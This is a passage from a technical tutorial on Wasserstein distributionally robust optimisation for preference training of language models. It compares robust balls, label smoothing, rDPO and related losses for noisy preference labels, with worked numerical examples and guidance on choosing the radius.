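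### Check what the radius bounds

Papers differ in what the radius limits. Kuhn and colleagues define both common versions, in which the radius bounds either the total transport cost or the $p$-th root of that cost. The two agree for $p=1$ and can differ greatly otherwise. If a flip counts as a distance of 1 and $p=2$, flipping a share $s$ of the labels has a transport cost of $s$ and a Wasserstein distance of $\sqrt{s}$. A radius of 0.1 then allows 10% of the labels to flip if it bounds the cost, but only 1% if it bounds the distance.

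The WDPO paper mixes the two conventions. It defines its distance without the root, so its radius formally bounds the transport cost. But its practical algorithm, for $p=2$, adds a penalty proportional to the radius, and that approximation is correct only when the radius bounds the root of the cost. *TPO* defines its prompt cost as half a squared distance, so a radius of 0.02 corresponds to moving an embedding by 0.2.

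The cost of flipping a label similarly depends on how the labels are coded and scaled. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues code them as −1 and +1 and set the cost of a change to $\kappa|y-y'|/2$, so a flip costs $\kappa$. Leaving out the division by two doubles that cost, while keeping it but coding the labels as 0 and 1 halves the cost. When copying a setting from a paper, it is safest to work out the cost of one flip and divide the permitted total cost by it. This gives the largest share of labels that can flip, which is comparable across papers.

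### The duality theorem

Strong duality turns the robust loss into a minimum over a single number, $\lambda$. If $\rho$ bounds the transport cost, the theorem reads

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(\xi)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sup_{\xi}\big[\ell_\theta(\xi)-\lambda\,c(\xi_i,\xi)\big]\right\}.$$

Here sup means a maximum that the opponent can approach but may not reach. If $\rho$ bounds the $p$-th root instead, $\lambda\rho^p$ replaces $\lambda\rho$.

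The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of transport cost, applied to every change the opponent makes in place of a fixed limit on the total. At each observed example $\xi_i$, the opponent picks the replacement $\xi$ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty. The sum averages these penalised losses, and the term $\lambda\rho$ is the penalty for using the whole budget $\rho$. If $\lambda$ is too low, the opponent makes more changes than the budget allows and the average is too high. If $\lambda$ is too high, the opponent changes little and $\lambda\rho$ is too high. The minimum lies in between, where the opponent would choose to use the budget, if using it is worthwhile at all.

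One half of the theorem, that the right-hand side is never below the left, takes only a few lines to prove. Any distribution in the ball has a transport plan that costs at most $\rho$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the distribution's expected loss equals its expected penalised loss plus $\lambda$ times the cost of the plan. The penalised loss at each example is at most the supremum in the formula, and the cost is at most $\rho$, so the expected loss is at most the right-hand side. It is harder to show that some $\lambda$ makes the two sides equal. Gao and Kleywegt do this by constructing distributions whose expected losses come as close to the right-hand side as desired.

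Their conditions are mild:

- The examples live in a complete, separable metric space, which covers numerical features combined with labels.
- The loss has a finite average over the centre and is upper semicontinuous in the example. Any continuous loss qualifies, and so do some with jumps.
- The loss grows no faster than the transport cost, up to a constant factor.
- The radius is positive. At radius zero, the result still holds if the growth condition does.

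Gao and Kleywegt's version of the theorem uses costs that are powers of a distance. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) restates it for general costs, including the infinite ones that designs such as *TPO*'s require. Neither version requires a convex loss, so the theorem also holds for neural networks. But it gives no easy way to find the worst replacement for each example, which can be very hard for a neural network.

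The 80/20 example shows the theorem at work. The ordinary model gives A an 80% chance, so its loss is 0.223 on a label favouring A and 1.609 on one favouring B. Flipping a label from A to B raises the loss by 1.386. With a flip cost of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the formula becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{0.1\lambda+0.8\max(0.223,\;1.609-\lambda)+0.2\times1.609\big\}.$$

Below a penalty of 1.386, the opponent would flip every A label, which would use eight times the budget. Above it, the opponent would flip none. At exactly 1.386, the opponent is indifferent, and the expression reaches its minimum of 0.639. This equals the same model's loss on the 70/30 split, the worst distribution in the ball. The best penalty is also the rate at which the robust loss rises with the radius, so in this example each further 0.01 of radius adds about 0.014.

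Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which each observed example moves whole to a single place, except for at most one that splits between two places. With ten preference pairs, a flip cost of 1 and a shared radius of 0.25, the opponent would reverse two labels completely and half the weight of a third.

### Robust logistic regression

For a logistic regression, the worst replacement for each example is easy to find, and the whole training problem becomes a convex programme. This is the main result of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues. Let $x_i$ be the features of an example, $y_i$ its label (−1 or +1) and $\theta$ the model's weights. The margin is $m_i=y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$, as before. The transport cost is again the feature distance plus $\kappa$ for a flip. The robust model solves

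$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\theta,\,\lambda,\,s}\quad & \lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \log(1+e^{-m_i})\le s_i \quad\text{for every } i,\\
& \log(1+e^{m_i})-\lambda\kappa\le s_i \quad\text{for every } i,\\
& \|\theta\|_*\le\lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The same programme can train a simple reward model whose scores are weighted sums of an answer's features. In that case $x_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features.

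The objective is the right-hand side of the duality theorem, and $s_i$ stands for the worst penalised loss at example $i$. The first constraint covers the case where the opponent leaves the example unchanged, so $s_i$ is at least the ordinary loss. The second covers a flipped label, which reverses the sign of the margin and incurs a penalty of $\lambda\kappa$.

The third constraint deals with changes to the features. The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise as the features move. If $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of distance, were smaller than this rate, the opponent could keep moving an example further away, and the loss would outgrow the penalty without limit. When $\lambda$ is at least this large, moving the features never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so only changes to the label need to be considered. The dual norm depends on how the trainer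 measures distance between features. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the distance is the largest change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero.

A flip raises the loss on an example by exactly its margin, since $\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m$. At the best price $\lambda$, the robust loss therefore equals

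$$\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\;m_i-\lambda\kappa).$$

The last term, the extra penalty for doubtful labels, affects only examples where the model confidently agrees with the label. Examples with a negative margin, where the model contradicts the label, are the most likely to be mislabelled, but they do not contribute to this term because the opponent cannot raise the loss by flipping their labels.

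A small example shows the effect of $\kappa$. Suppose the weights have a dual norm of 1, the radius is 0.1, and four examples have margins of 3, 2, 1 and −1. Their average ordinary loss is 0.45.

| Cost of a flip, $\kappa$ | Best price, $\lambda$ | What the opponent does | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Flips 40% of the example with margin 3 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | Flips 16% of the example with margin 3 | 0.57 |
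| 5 | 1 | Moves features and flips nothing | 0.55 |
| Infinite | 1 | Moves features and flips nothing | 0.55 |

The opponent prefers flipping a label to changing features only when the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary and further than $\kappa$ from it. The boundary is where the model gives both labels an equal chance, and an example's distance from it is the margin divided by the dual norm. Setting $\kappa$ to 5 when no example is more than 3 from the boundary therefore in effect removes the protection against wrong labels. If $\kappa$ is no more than twice the radius, the opponent can flip half of the probability mass on every example. The best response is then to set all model weights to zero and give every label a 50% chance.

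When $\kappa$ is infinite, the second constraint never binds, and the programme shrinks to

$$\min_\theta\;\rho\|\theta\|_*+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+e^{-m_i}).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which statisticians used long before Wasserstein DRO. The theory reinterprets the strength of the penalty as the radius of a ball. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that, under this interpretation, the method assumes that the features fully determine the label and that every recorded label is exact. They consider this belief untenable in most applications and describe $\kappa$ as the trainer's trust in the labels. So a trainer who adds such a penalty to guard against wrong labels is using a version of the method that treats every label as correct.

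The lower rows of the table also show that order 1 needs care. The logistic loss never rises quite as fast as the dual norm allows, but it gets closer the further an example moves in the wrong direction. The opponent therefore does best by moving a tiny share of the data extremely far. The robust loss of 0.55 is the limit as that share shrinks and the distance grows, and no distribution attains it.

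### Why divergence balls miss flipped labels

A KL ball can reweight the recorded examples but cannot create new ones, such as a pair with its label flipped. Kuhn and colleagues show that the same holds for the usual (Pearson) chi-squared divergence, but not for every divergence. For example, an unrestricted total variation ball can place weight on unseen examples. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance in which every change to an example has a cost of 1, so changing a label costs the same as turning the whole example into nonsense. When only labels may change, the total variation and Wasserstein distances are the same.

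Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, calculate the penalty that different balls impose when the radius is small. With KL, chi-squared and other smooth divergences, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses across the observed examples. With a Wasserstein ball, it is proportional to the largest increase in loss per unit of distance that changing any one example can cause.

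The difference is large for a model that has memorised its labels. A model with a margin of 5 on every training pair has a loss of about 0.007 on each. Because the losses are all equal, reweighting the pairs has no effect, and the robust loss over a KL ball is 0.007 at any radius. A Wasserstein ball with a flip cost of 1 and a radius of 0.1 lets the opponent flip a tenth of the labels, and each flip adds 5 to the loss on that pair. The robust loss is then 0.507, and training can lower it by making the model less confident.

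A Wasserstein ball is not always the better choice. For a standard inventory problem, Gotoh and colleagues find that the Wasserstein penalty is the same for every decision, so a small ball gives no reason to prefer one decision to another. They also warn that a model can be more robust than the ordinary one by one measure and less robust by another.

DPO-PRO tries to get around the limits of a divergence by applying it to the preference rate instead of to whole examples. Let $q$ be the recorded rate at which people prefer the first answer in a pair. The opponent may choose any rate $p$ with

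$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q).$$

If the model favours the first answer, the worst rate is $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or 0 if that is negative. If it favours the second, the worst rate is $q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or 1 if that is greater than 1. Training uses the worst rate in place of the recorded one, which requires no search and almost no extra computation. This amounts to adding a penalty to the DPO loss, equal to the shift in the rate times the size of the model's margin. The penalty is largest when the model is confident about a pair on which people are divided.

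The table compares the chi-squared ball with a Wasserstein ball centred on the same rate, with a flip cost of 1 and a radius of 0.1. The chi-squared radius is 0.0625, so that the two balls agree at a rate of 0.8. In each row the model favours the first answer.

| Recorded rate, $q$ | Worst rate, DPO-PRO | Worst rate, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.896 | 0.85 |
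| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

DPO-PRO's ball shrinks as the recorded rate approaches 0 or 1, and it vanishes at a hard label, where the method becomes standard DPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* presents this as a natural way to handle binary labels, by treating them as the truth. That makes sense for a pair on which a hundred people agreed, but much less for a pair that one person judged in a hurry, which also has a recorded rate of 1. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the method offers no protection where there is the least evidence. A confident language-model judge has much the same effect, because at rates close to 0 or 1 the ball allows for very little error by the judge.

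The paper's remedy is to smooth hard labels, replacing 1 with, say, 0.95. This restores the ball, which reaches down to 0.896 in the table. But about half of the drop from 1 comes from moving the centre, and the trainer has to choose the amount of smoothing, which is much like guessing a flip rate. A Wasserstein ball requires a similar guess for its radius, but it needs no smoothing first.

### When the budget goes to irrelevant prompts

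*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that when the ball covers whole examples, the opponent can put weight on prompts and answers that hardly anyone would write. Training must then reduce the loss on these examples, which makes the model too cautious and slows its progress on realistic data.

The duality theorem shows how this happens. A single budget puts a single multiplier on all costs, so the opponent makes whichever changes raise the loss most per unit of cost. Suppose flipping a label costs 1 and raises the loss by 2, while shifting the embedding of some prompt costs 0.5 and raises the loss by 3 because the network behaves erratically there. The shift raises the loss by 6 per unit of cost and the flip by only 2, so the opponent spends the budget on embeddings for as long as such shifts are available. The shifted embedding may not correspond to any text at all.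 A trainer who chose the ball because of unreliable labels therefore gets little protection against them. Raising the cost of changing prompts helps, as do separate radii like those in *TPO*. A KL ball avoids the problem because it only reweights examples already in the data, but this also means that it doesn't allow for flipped labels.

In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) trained a robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset and gradually enlarged the ball. Long before the ball was large enough to contain the test data, the model gave both classes a 50% chance for every patient. It predicted best at a radius of about 1% of the distance to the test data, too small for the ball's guarantee to apply.

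Frogner and colleagues keep the large ball but remove the unrealistic distributions from it. They require the features in every permitted distribution to match a large unlabelled sample, which is usually much easier to get than a labelled one, and they set upper and lower limits on the share of each label. The opponent can still choose which labels go with which features, within the transport budget, but cannot invent new features. A version of the duality theorem still holds, with an additional multiplier for each limit on the label shares. On 14 real datasets, the restricted method often produced a useful classifier and a meaningful guarantee where the ordinary ball produced neither.

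In preference training, a log of real users' prompts could serve as the unlabelled sample, since developers typically have far more prompts than judgements. The ball must be large enough to reach from the labelled prompts to the logged ones, or no distribution satisfies both requirements. The log must also resemble future use, because if users' questions later change, the restriction will have excluded the distribution on which the model is used.

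## What happens when only labels may flip

A trainer who trusts the prompts and answers but doubts the labels can assign an infinite transport cost to changing anything except the labels. The opponent can then only flip labels, and the robust loss has a formula short enough to check by hand. *TPO* derives this formula for preference pairs. Label smoothing and noise correction, two older remedies for noisy labels, lead to very similar formulas, so it is easy to see where the methods agree and where they counteract each other.

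### The loss on one pair

Take a pair with a single label and let a flip cost 1. The radius $\rho$ is then the largest share of the label's weight that can move to the other answer. Write $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ for the logistic loss at margin $m$. If the opponent moves a share $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m,$$

because reversing a label raises the logistic loss by exactly the margin. The opponent may choose any $\varepsilon$ from 0 to $\rho$. If the margin is positive, the opponent uses the whole allowance. If it is negative, a flip would lower the loss, so the opponent leaves the label alone. The robust loss is therefore

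$$\ell_{\text{ball}}(m)=\ell(m)+\rho\,\max(0,m).$$

In ordinary training, a larger margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less. The ball adds a penalty that grows at the constant rate $\rho$, so at some point a larger margin no longer pays. For a positive margin, the slope of the robust loss is $\rho-1/(1+e^{m})$, which is zero at

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

This is positive only if $\rho$ is below one half. If $\rho$ is one half or more, the penalty outweighs the gain at any positive margin, so the best margin is 0. The best margin is never negative, because negative margins carry no penalty and raising them towards zero lowers the loss.

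| Radius, $\rho$ | Best margin | Probability for the answer labelled better | Robust loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 95% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

Up to one half, the radius is simply the probability that the best model leaves for the other answer.

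In DPO, a cap on the margin can still allow large changes in the odds between two answers. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference in log-probabilities, so with $\beta=0.1$ a margin of 1.39 corresponds to a difference of 13.9. This means training has multiplied the odds of the better answer against the other by about a million, compared with the reference model. For long texts, this takes only a small change per word, since making each of 200 words about 7% likelier is enough.

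The formula extends to rankings of more than two answers. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which people pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. The robust loss is $1-\rho$ times the loss on the recorded ranking plus $\rho$ times the loss on the worst possible ranking. The worst ranking lists the answers from the model's lowest score to its highest, so a computer can find it by sorting instead of trying every order. Suppose a model gives three answers scores of 2, 1 and 0, in agreement with the recorded ranking. The ordinary loss is 0.72, the loss on the reversed ranking is 3.72, and a radius of $\rho = 0.1$ gives a robust loss of 1.02. This ball uses total variation, so a complete reversal counts the same as a swap of two neighbours. If annotators mostly confuse answers of similar quality, a transport cost that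 counts the swapped pairs would describe their errors better.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing moves a fixed share of every label to the other answer, whatever the model predicts. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO, or cDPO, applies it to preference pairs. With a share of $\rho$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(m)=\ell(m)+\rho m.$$

For positive margins, the label-smoothing loss equals the robust loss, and for any $\rho$ below one half, both losses are minimised at the same margin. So putting a label-only ball around each recorded label and training to the optimum on separate pairs is, in effect, label smoothing.

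The two losses differ only on pairs where the model contradicts the label. On those pairs, smoothing lowers the loss and weakens the pair's pull, which is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin increases. At a margin of −1, the pull is 0.73 both in ordinary training and with the ball, but 0.53 under smoothing with $\rho=0.2$.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) treats smoothing as one of three ways to use the same set of possible labels. Pessimistic training uses the worst label in the set, optimistic training uses the best, and smoothing is neutral. For a preference pair, the pessimistic penalty is $\rho\max(0,m)$, the optimistic penalty is $\rho\min(0,m)$, and the neutral penalty is their sum. Label smoothing is therefore pessimistic where the model agrees with the label and optimistic where it disagrees. The paper's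 general formula for the pessimistic loss always moves the full share away from the recorded label. With two answers, this reproduces label smoothing, and it is the true worst case only if the model gives the recorded label a probability of at least one half.

Label smoothing is optimistic about examples with negative margins, in that it lowers their loss. This helps when some training labels are already wrong, because wrongly labelled examples tend to end up with negative margins. Judging by the losses alone, there is little reason to prefer the Wasserstein ball for that purpose.

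### Correcting for a known flip rate

Noise correction tries to undo the flips. The best-known version for preference pairs is rDPO, short for robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). They look for a loss that, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the clean labels. Subtracting a multiple $c$ of the margin achieves this. If a pair has a margin of $m$ under its correct label and annotators flip a share $\rho$ of labels, the average of $\ell(m)-cm$ over the flips is

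$$(1-\rho)\big(\ell(m)-cm\big)+\rho\big(\ell(-m)+cm\big)=\ell(m)+\rho m-(1-2\rho)\,cm.$$

The last two terms cancel if $c=\rho/(1-2\rho)$, which gives

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(m)=\ell(m)-\frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,m.$$

When the margin is positive, the Wasserstein ball and rDPO push it in opposite directions. At a flip rate of 0.2, the ball adds 0.2 times the margin to the loss, which pushes the margin down, while rDPO subtracts one third of the margin, which pushes it up. This is because rDPO removes the disagreement that past flips created among the labels, whereas the ball guards against further flips.

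Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct for random flips with a different loss:

$$\ell_{\text{URM}}(m)=-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

They call it the unbiased reward model (URM) loss. Apart from a constant, it is the negative log-probability of the recorded label when people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and annotators then flip a share $\rho$ of the labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues consider the same loss and reject it because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss, but with enough labels per pair its minimum is still in the right place.

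The table shows the pull of a pair under each loss, with $\rho=0.2$ throughout. A negative number means that training lowers the margin.

| Margin | Ordinary training | Label-only ball | Label smoothing | rDPO | URM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |

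The rDPO loss adds the same amount, a third, to every pull, including the pull of wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on a flipped pair this loss pushes harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO, and they rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. This works only if labels on the same or similar pairs balance each other. On a single label, the rDPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows, so it doesn't protect a model that can memorise each label separately. The URM loss, by contrast, never exceeds 1.39 on any pair at this flip rate, and its pull fades as a label is more strongly contradicted.

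### Several votes on the same pair

Take the earlier example again, in which annotators flipped a fifth of the labels and turned a true rate of 90% for A into a recorded 74%. Averaged over the recorded votes, the rDPO loss is lowest where

$$\sigma(m)=0.74+\frac{0.2}{1-2\times 0.2}\,(0.74-0.26)=0.9.$$

Wang and colleagues get the same result, and they also prove a formula that corrects a model after ordinary training:

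$$m_{\text{clean}}=\log\frac{e^{m}-a}{1-a\,e^{m}}.$$

A model that has learned the 74% has a margin of 1.05. With $a=0.25$, the formula gives a margin of 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% chance of A.

With several votes, it also matters whether the ball surrounds each vote or the overall rate. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a ball around the overall rate, containing every rate within $\rho$ of the recorded one. The penalty becomes $\rho|m|$ because the opponent can move the rate against the model in either direction. This formula requires the recorded rate to be more than $\rho$ from both 0 and 1. At a hard label, the rate can move in only one direction, so the penalty applies only to positive margins.

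| Method, with $\rho=0.2$ | Chance the model gives A | What happens to the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74% | They stay as recorded |
| Label smoothing | 64% | A fifth of the votes on each side switch |
| Ball around each vote | 59% | A fifth of A's votes switch to B |
| Ball around the overall rate | 54% | Votes worth a fifth of the total switch from A to B |
| rDPO or URM loss | 90% | The method undoes the assumed flips |

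Both balls set the margin to zero when the vote is close. With a radius of 0.2, a ball around each vote does so whenever the majority is 62.5% or smaller, and a ball around the overall rate does so up to 70%. A model trained on a 3–2 vote therefore learns no preference between the two answers. Label smoothing would still give the majority's answer a 56% chance, and rDPO would give it 67%. Treating a 3–2 vote as a tie is reasonable if the users may well lean the other way, but it wastes information if the two dissenters clicked carelessly.

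### What the correction assumes

Correction recovers 90% only if the trainer assumes the right flip rate. With the same votes, an assumed rate of 0.1 gives 80%. An assumed rate of 0.3 gives 110%, which no model can reach, so training raises the margin without limit. This happens whenever the assumed rate exceeds the minority's share of the votes, here 26%.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the trainer knows the flip rate, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. The held-out labels need to be cleaner than the training labels, or the evaluation must also correct for flips, because on equally noisy labels a model that predicts 74% has a lower ordinary loss than one that predicts the true 90%.

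Wang and colleagues criticise rDPO because it needs a precise flip rate. Their own loss also contains a rate, which they tune, and they prove that setting it too high still leads to the right solution. But they assume that one answer in each pair is always truly preferred, so complete confidence is correct. If a tenth of people sincerely prefer B, too high a rate makes the model treat their votes as mistakes. Too large a radius for the ball instead pushes the model's prediction towards a tie.

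Both corrections also assume that every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped. If close pairs are mislabelled more often, as in the second noise model of Im and Li, a single average rate corrects the clear pairs too much and the close ones too little. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a flip probability for each pair, which means the trainer has many more quantities to estimate. A pair with a probability of one half has no influence on training, and above one half the method trains towards the opposite label.

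Knowing the flip rate exactly does not restore the information lost to the flips. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

### One budget for the whole dataset

So far, each label or rate has had its own allowance. With one shared budget, the opponent can use all of it on a few pairs. A made-up dataset of five pairs, with margins of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, illustrates this. The numbers that follow are hand calculations, not results from a published experiment.

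The average ordinary loss is 0.46. Suppose a flip has transport cost 1 and the shared radius is 0.2, which allows one complete flip among the five pairs. Flipping a label adds the pair's margin to its loss, so the opponent picks the pair with the largest margin, 3, which raises the average by 3/5 to 1.06. If each pair had its own allowance of 0.2 instead, the opponent would partly flip the four labels with positive margins, and the average would rise only to 0.72.

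In general, separate allowances add $\rho$ times the average of $\max(0,m)$ over all pairs. A shared budget adds $\rho$ times that quantity's average over only the most confident fraction $\rho$ of the pairs. The shared-budget result agrees with the robust logistic regression of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, in which the extra penalty for doubtful labels applies only to margins above the threshold $\lambda\kappa$. In this example, if features cannot change, any threshold between 2 and 3 gives the robust loss of 1.06.

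The next table compares each pair's pull with the chance that its label is wrong. The chances in the second column hold if annotators flipped a fifth of all labels at random and the model's scores are correct.

| Margin | Chance of a flipped label | Pull, ordinary training | Pull, separate allowances | Pull, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
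| 1 | 8% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 40% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The opponent flips the label that is least likely to be wrong. The pair with margin −1 looks by far the most likely to be mislabelled, yet it keeps its full weight under both kinds of budget. With separate allowances, its share of the total upward pull on the margins rises from 47% in ordinary training to 75%, because the ball weakens or reverses the pull of every other pair.

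That choice makes sense as protection against shift, because users who disagreed about the pair with margin 3 would cause a large new loss. But finding errors in the existing labels requires the opposite choice.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a method that works in the opposite way to the Wasserstein ball. It leaves a pair alone if the model agrees with its label, and reduces or reverses the pair's weight if the model contradicts the label strongly enough. They object to a single flip rate for the whole dataset because it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. But they also prove that, even if the true scores are known and a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or correct, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, where $m$ is the margin. At a margin of 1 or −1 that is 27%,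 so a pair that looks mislabelled may well record somebody's honest opinion.

Shared and separate budgets lead to the same final margins if the model can set every margin independently. Under a shared budget, the opponent attacks the largest margin, training lowers it, and the opponent moves on to the next. This process settles when all margins are equal, and the best common value is again $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$. With a radius of 0.2, both budgets lead to a margin of 1.39 on all five pairs. This includes the pair that started at −1, so if its label was wrong, the model ends up giving the worse answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The final margins differ between the budgets only if the pairs constrain one another, for example because a simple reward model scores them all with the same few features.

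*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) uses ten images of handwritten 3s and 8s and a fixed classifier to illustrate the case where inputs can change too, and a single radius limits both label flips and image distortions. With an infinite flip cost, the opponent can only distort the images. With a flip cost of zero, flips use none of the radius, so the opponent can reverse any number of labels and still distort the images as much as the radius allows.

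A shared budget may not help against a deliberate attacker who can corrupt a limited number of labels, although that is where it looks most natural. One attack in *TPO*'s experiments flips the labels of the training pairs on which a reward model has the largest margins, the same pairs that the opponent in a shared ball would choose. But the attacker flips them before training, so a model that has kept the right preferences has large negative margins on those pairs, and neither kind of budget reduces their influence on training.

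## Choosing the radius

To choose the radius, a trainer has to decide what the ball should cover. The recorded data can differ from the distribution that matters because the sample is small, because some labels are wrong, or because the annotators' preferences differ from the users'. Collecting more labels in the same way helps only with the small sample. Unless stated otherwise, the radii below assume that flipping a label costs 1; a flip cost of $\kappa$ scales them by $\kappa$.

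### Sampling error

The classical approach makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, say 95%. Kuhn and colleagues state in their 2019 tutorial that, for a Wasserstein distance of order 1 and data with $d > 2$ dimensions, the required radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The result assumes independent examples and a distribution with light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare.

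This rate is too slow to be useful for text. Embeddings are often 768 numbers long, and with 100,000 examples $N^{-1/768}$ is about 0.99. With a single example it would be 1, so the other 99,999 reduce the radius by just over 1%. Halving the radius would take $2^{768}$ times as much data. Embeddings probably vary in far fewer than 768 independent directions, but even with 20, $N^{-1/20}$ would be about 0.56. Choosing a better centre doesn't help much either, because no distribution made up of $N$ points can approach a general continuous one at a faster rate.

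The ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 different pairs with one vote each, and on every pair 70% of people would prefer the longer answer. The true distribution gives each longer answer 70% of the votes, while the dataset gives it either all or none, so the two are 0.42 apart on average, however many pairs there are. With a radius of 0.42, a reward model that uses only length would treat every pair as a tie. But training such a model requires only the overall share of votes for longer answers, and a sample of this size estimates that share to within 0.003 in 95% of cases. A ball of radius 0.003 therefore usually contains a dataset from which ordinary training would produce exactly the right model.

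Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, turn this idea into a general criterion. They look for the smallest ball that contains, with the chosen confidence, at least one distribution for which the truly best model is optimal. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way and compute, for each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters.
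2. Use the spread of these gradients to simulate how far chance could push their average away from zero at the best model.
3. For each simulated deviation, work out how far the data would have to move to cancel it, measured as a squared distance and scaled up by $N$. Take the 95th percentile.
4. Divide by $N$. The result bounds the squared distance, so the radius is its square root.

The radius therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ as the data grow, for any fixed number of dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues mention a related result for the Wasserstein distance of order 1, in which a radius of order $\sqrt{\log d/N}$ preserves guarantees much like those of the classical approach. The result requires that the data distribution has a density and that the losses depend smoothly on the model's parameters.

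| Aim | Rate | Value for $N$ = 100,000 and $d$ = 768, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the true distribution | $N^{-1/d}$ | 0.99 |
| Keep the guarantee on the loss | $\sqrt{\log d/N}$ | 0.008 |
| Contain a distribution for which the best model is optimal | $N^{-1/2}$ | 0.003 |

The constants can change the radius a good deal. For linear regression with standardised features and normally distributed errors, Blanchet and colleagues give an explicit formula. With these numbers and 95% confidence, it sets the radius at about 0.035, eleven times the bare rate.

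The recipe also requires conditions that many preference models don't meet. The loss must be smooth and convex in the parameters, and a single model must be best. A logistic reward model on fixed features can meet these conditions, but a neural network can't. Step 3 also uses the derivative with respect to the data, which exists for embeddings but not for binary labels. In practice, most trainers can use this theory only for the rate and must find the constant by experiment.

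### Wrong labels

If annotators flipped a share $f$ of the labels, the transport cost of flipping them back is $\kappa f$, so a ball of radius $\kappa f$ around the recorded data contains the clean data. A smaller radius is sometimes enough because flips in opposite directions can partly cancel out. For example, when random flips at a rate of 0.2 lowered the share of one label from 90% to 74%, the distance was only 0.16. If the radius bounds the $p$-th root of the transport cost, it has to be $\kappa f^{1/p}$, which is 0.45 for a flip rate of 0.2 and an order of 2.

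This radius suits a budget shared across the dataset. If each pair has its own ball and only one label, a wrong label is a full flip away from the right one, so an allowance of 0.2 per pair is too small to include the right label, even though the average over the dataset is the same.

The quantity $\kappa f$ does not depend on the sample size. With a flip rate of 0.1, the noise is larger than $1/\sqrt N$ once the dataset has more than 100 labels, so in practically every preference dataset wrong labels matter more for the radius than sampling error does.

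Repeated annotation is the cheapest way to estimate $f$. If two annotators each flip a label with probability $f$, independently of each other, they disagree whenever exactly one of them errs. The share of disagreements is then $D=2f(1-f)$, which gives

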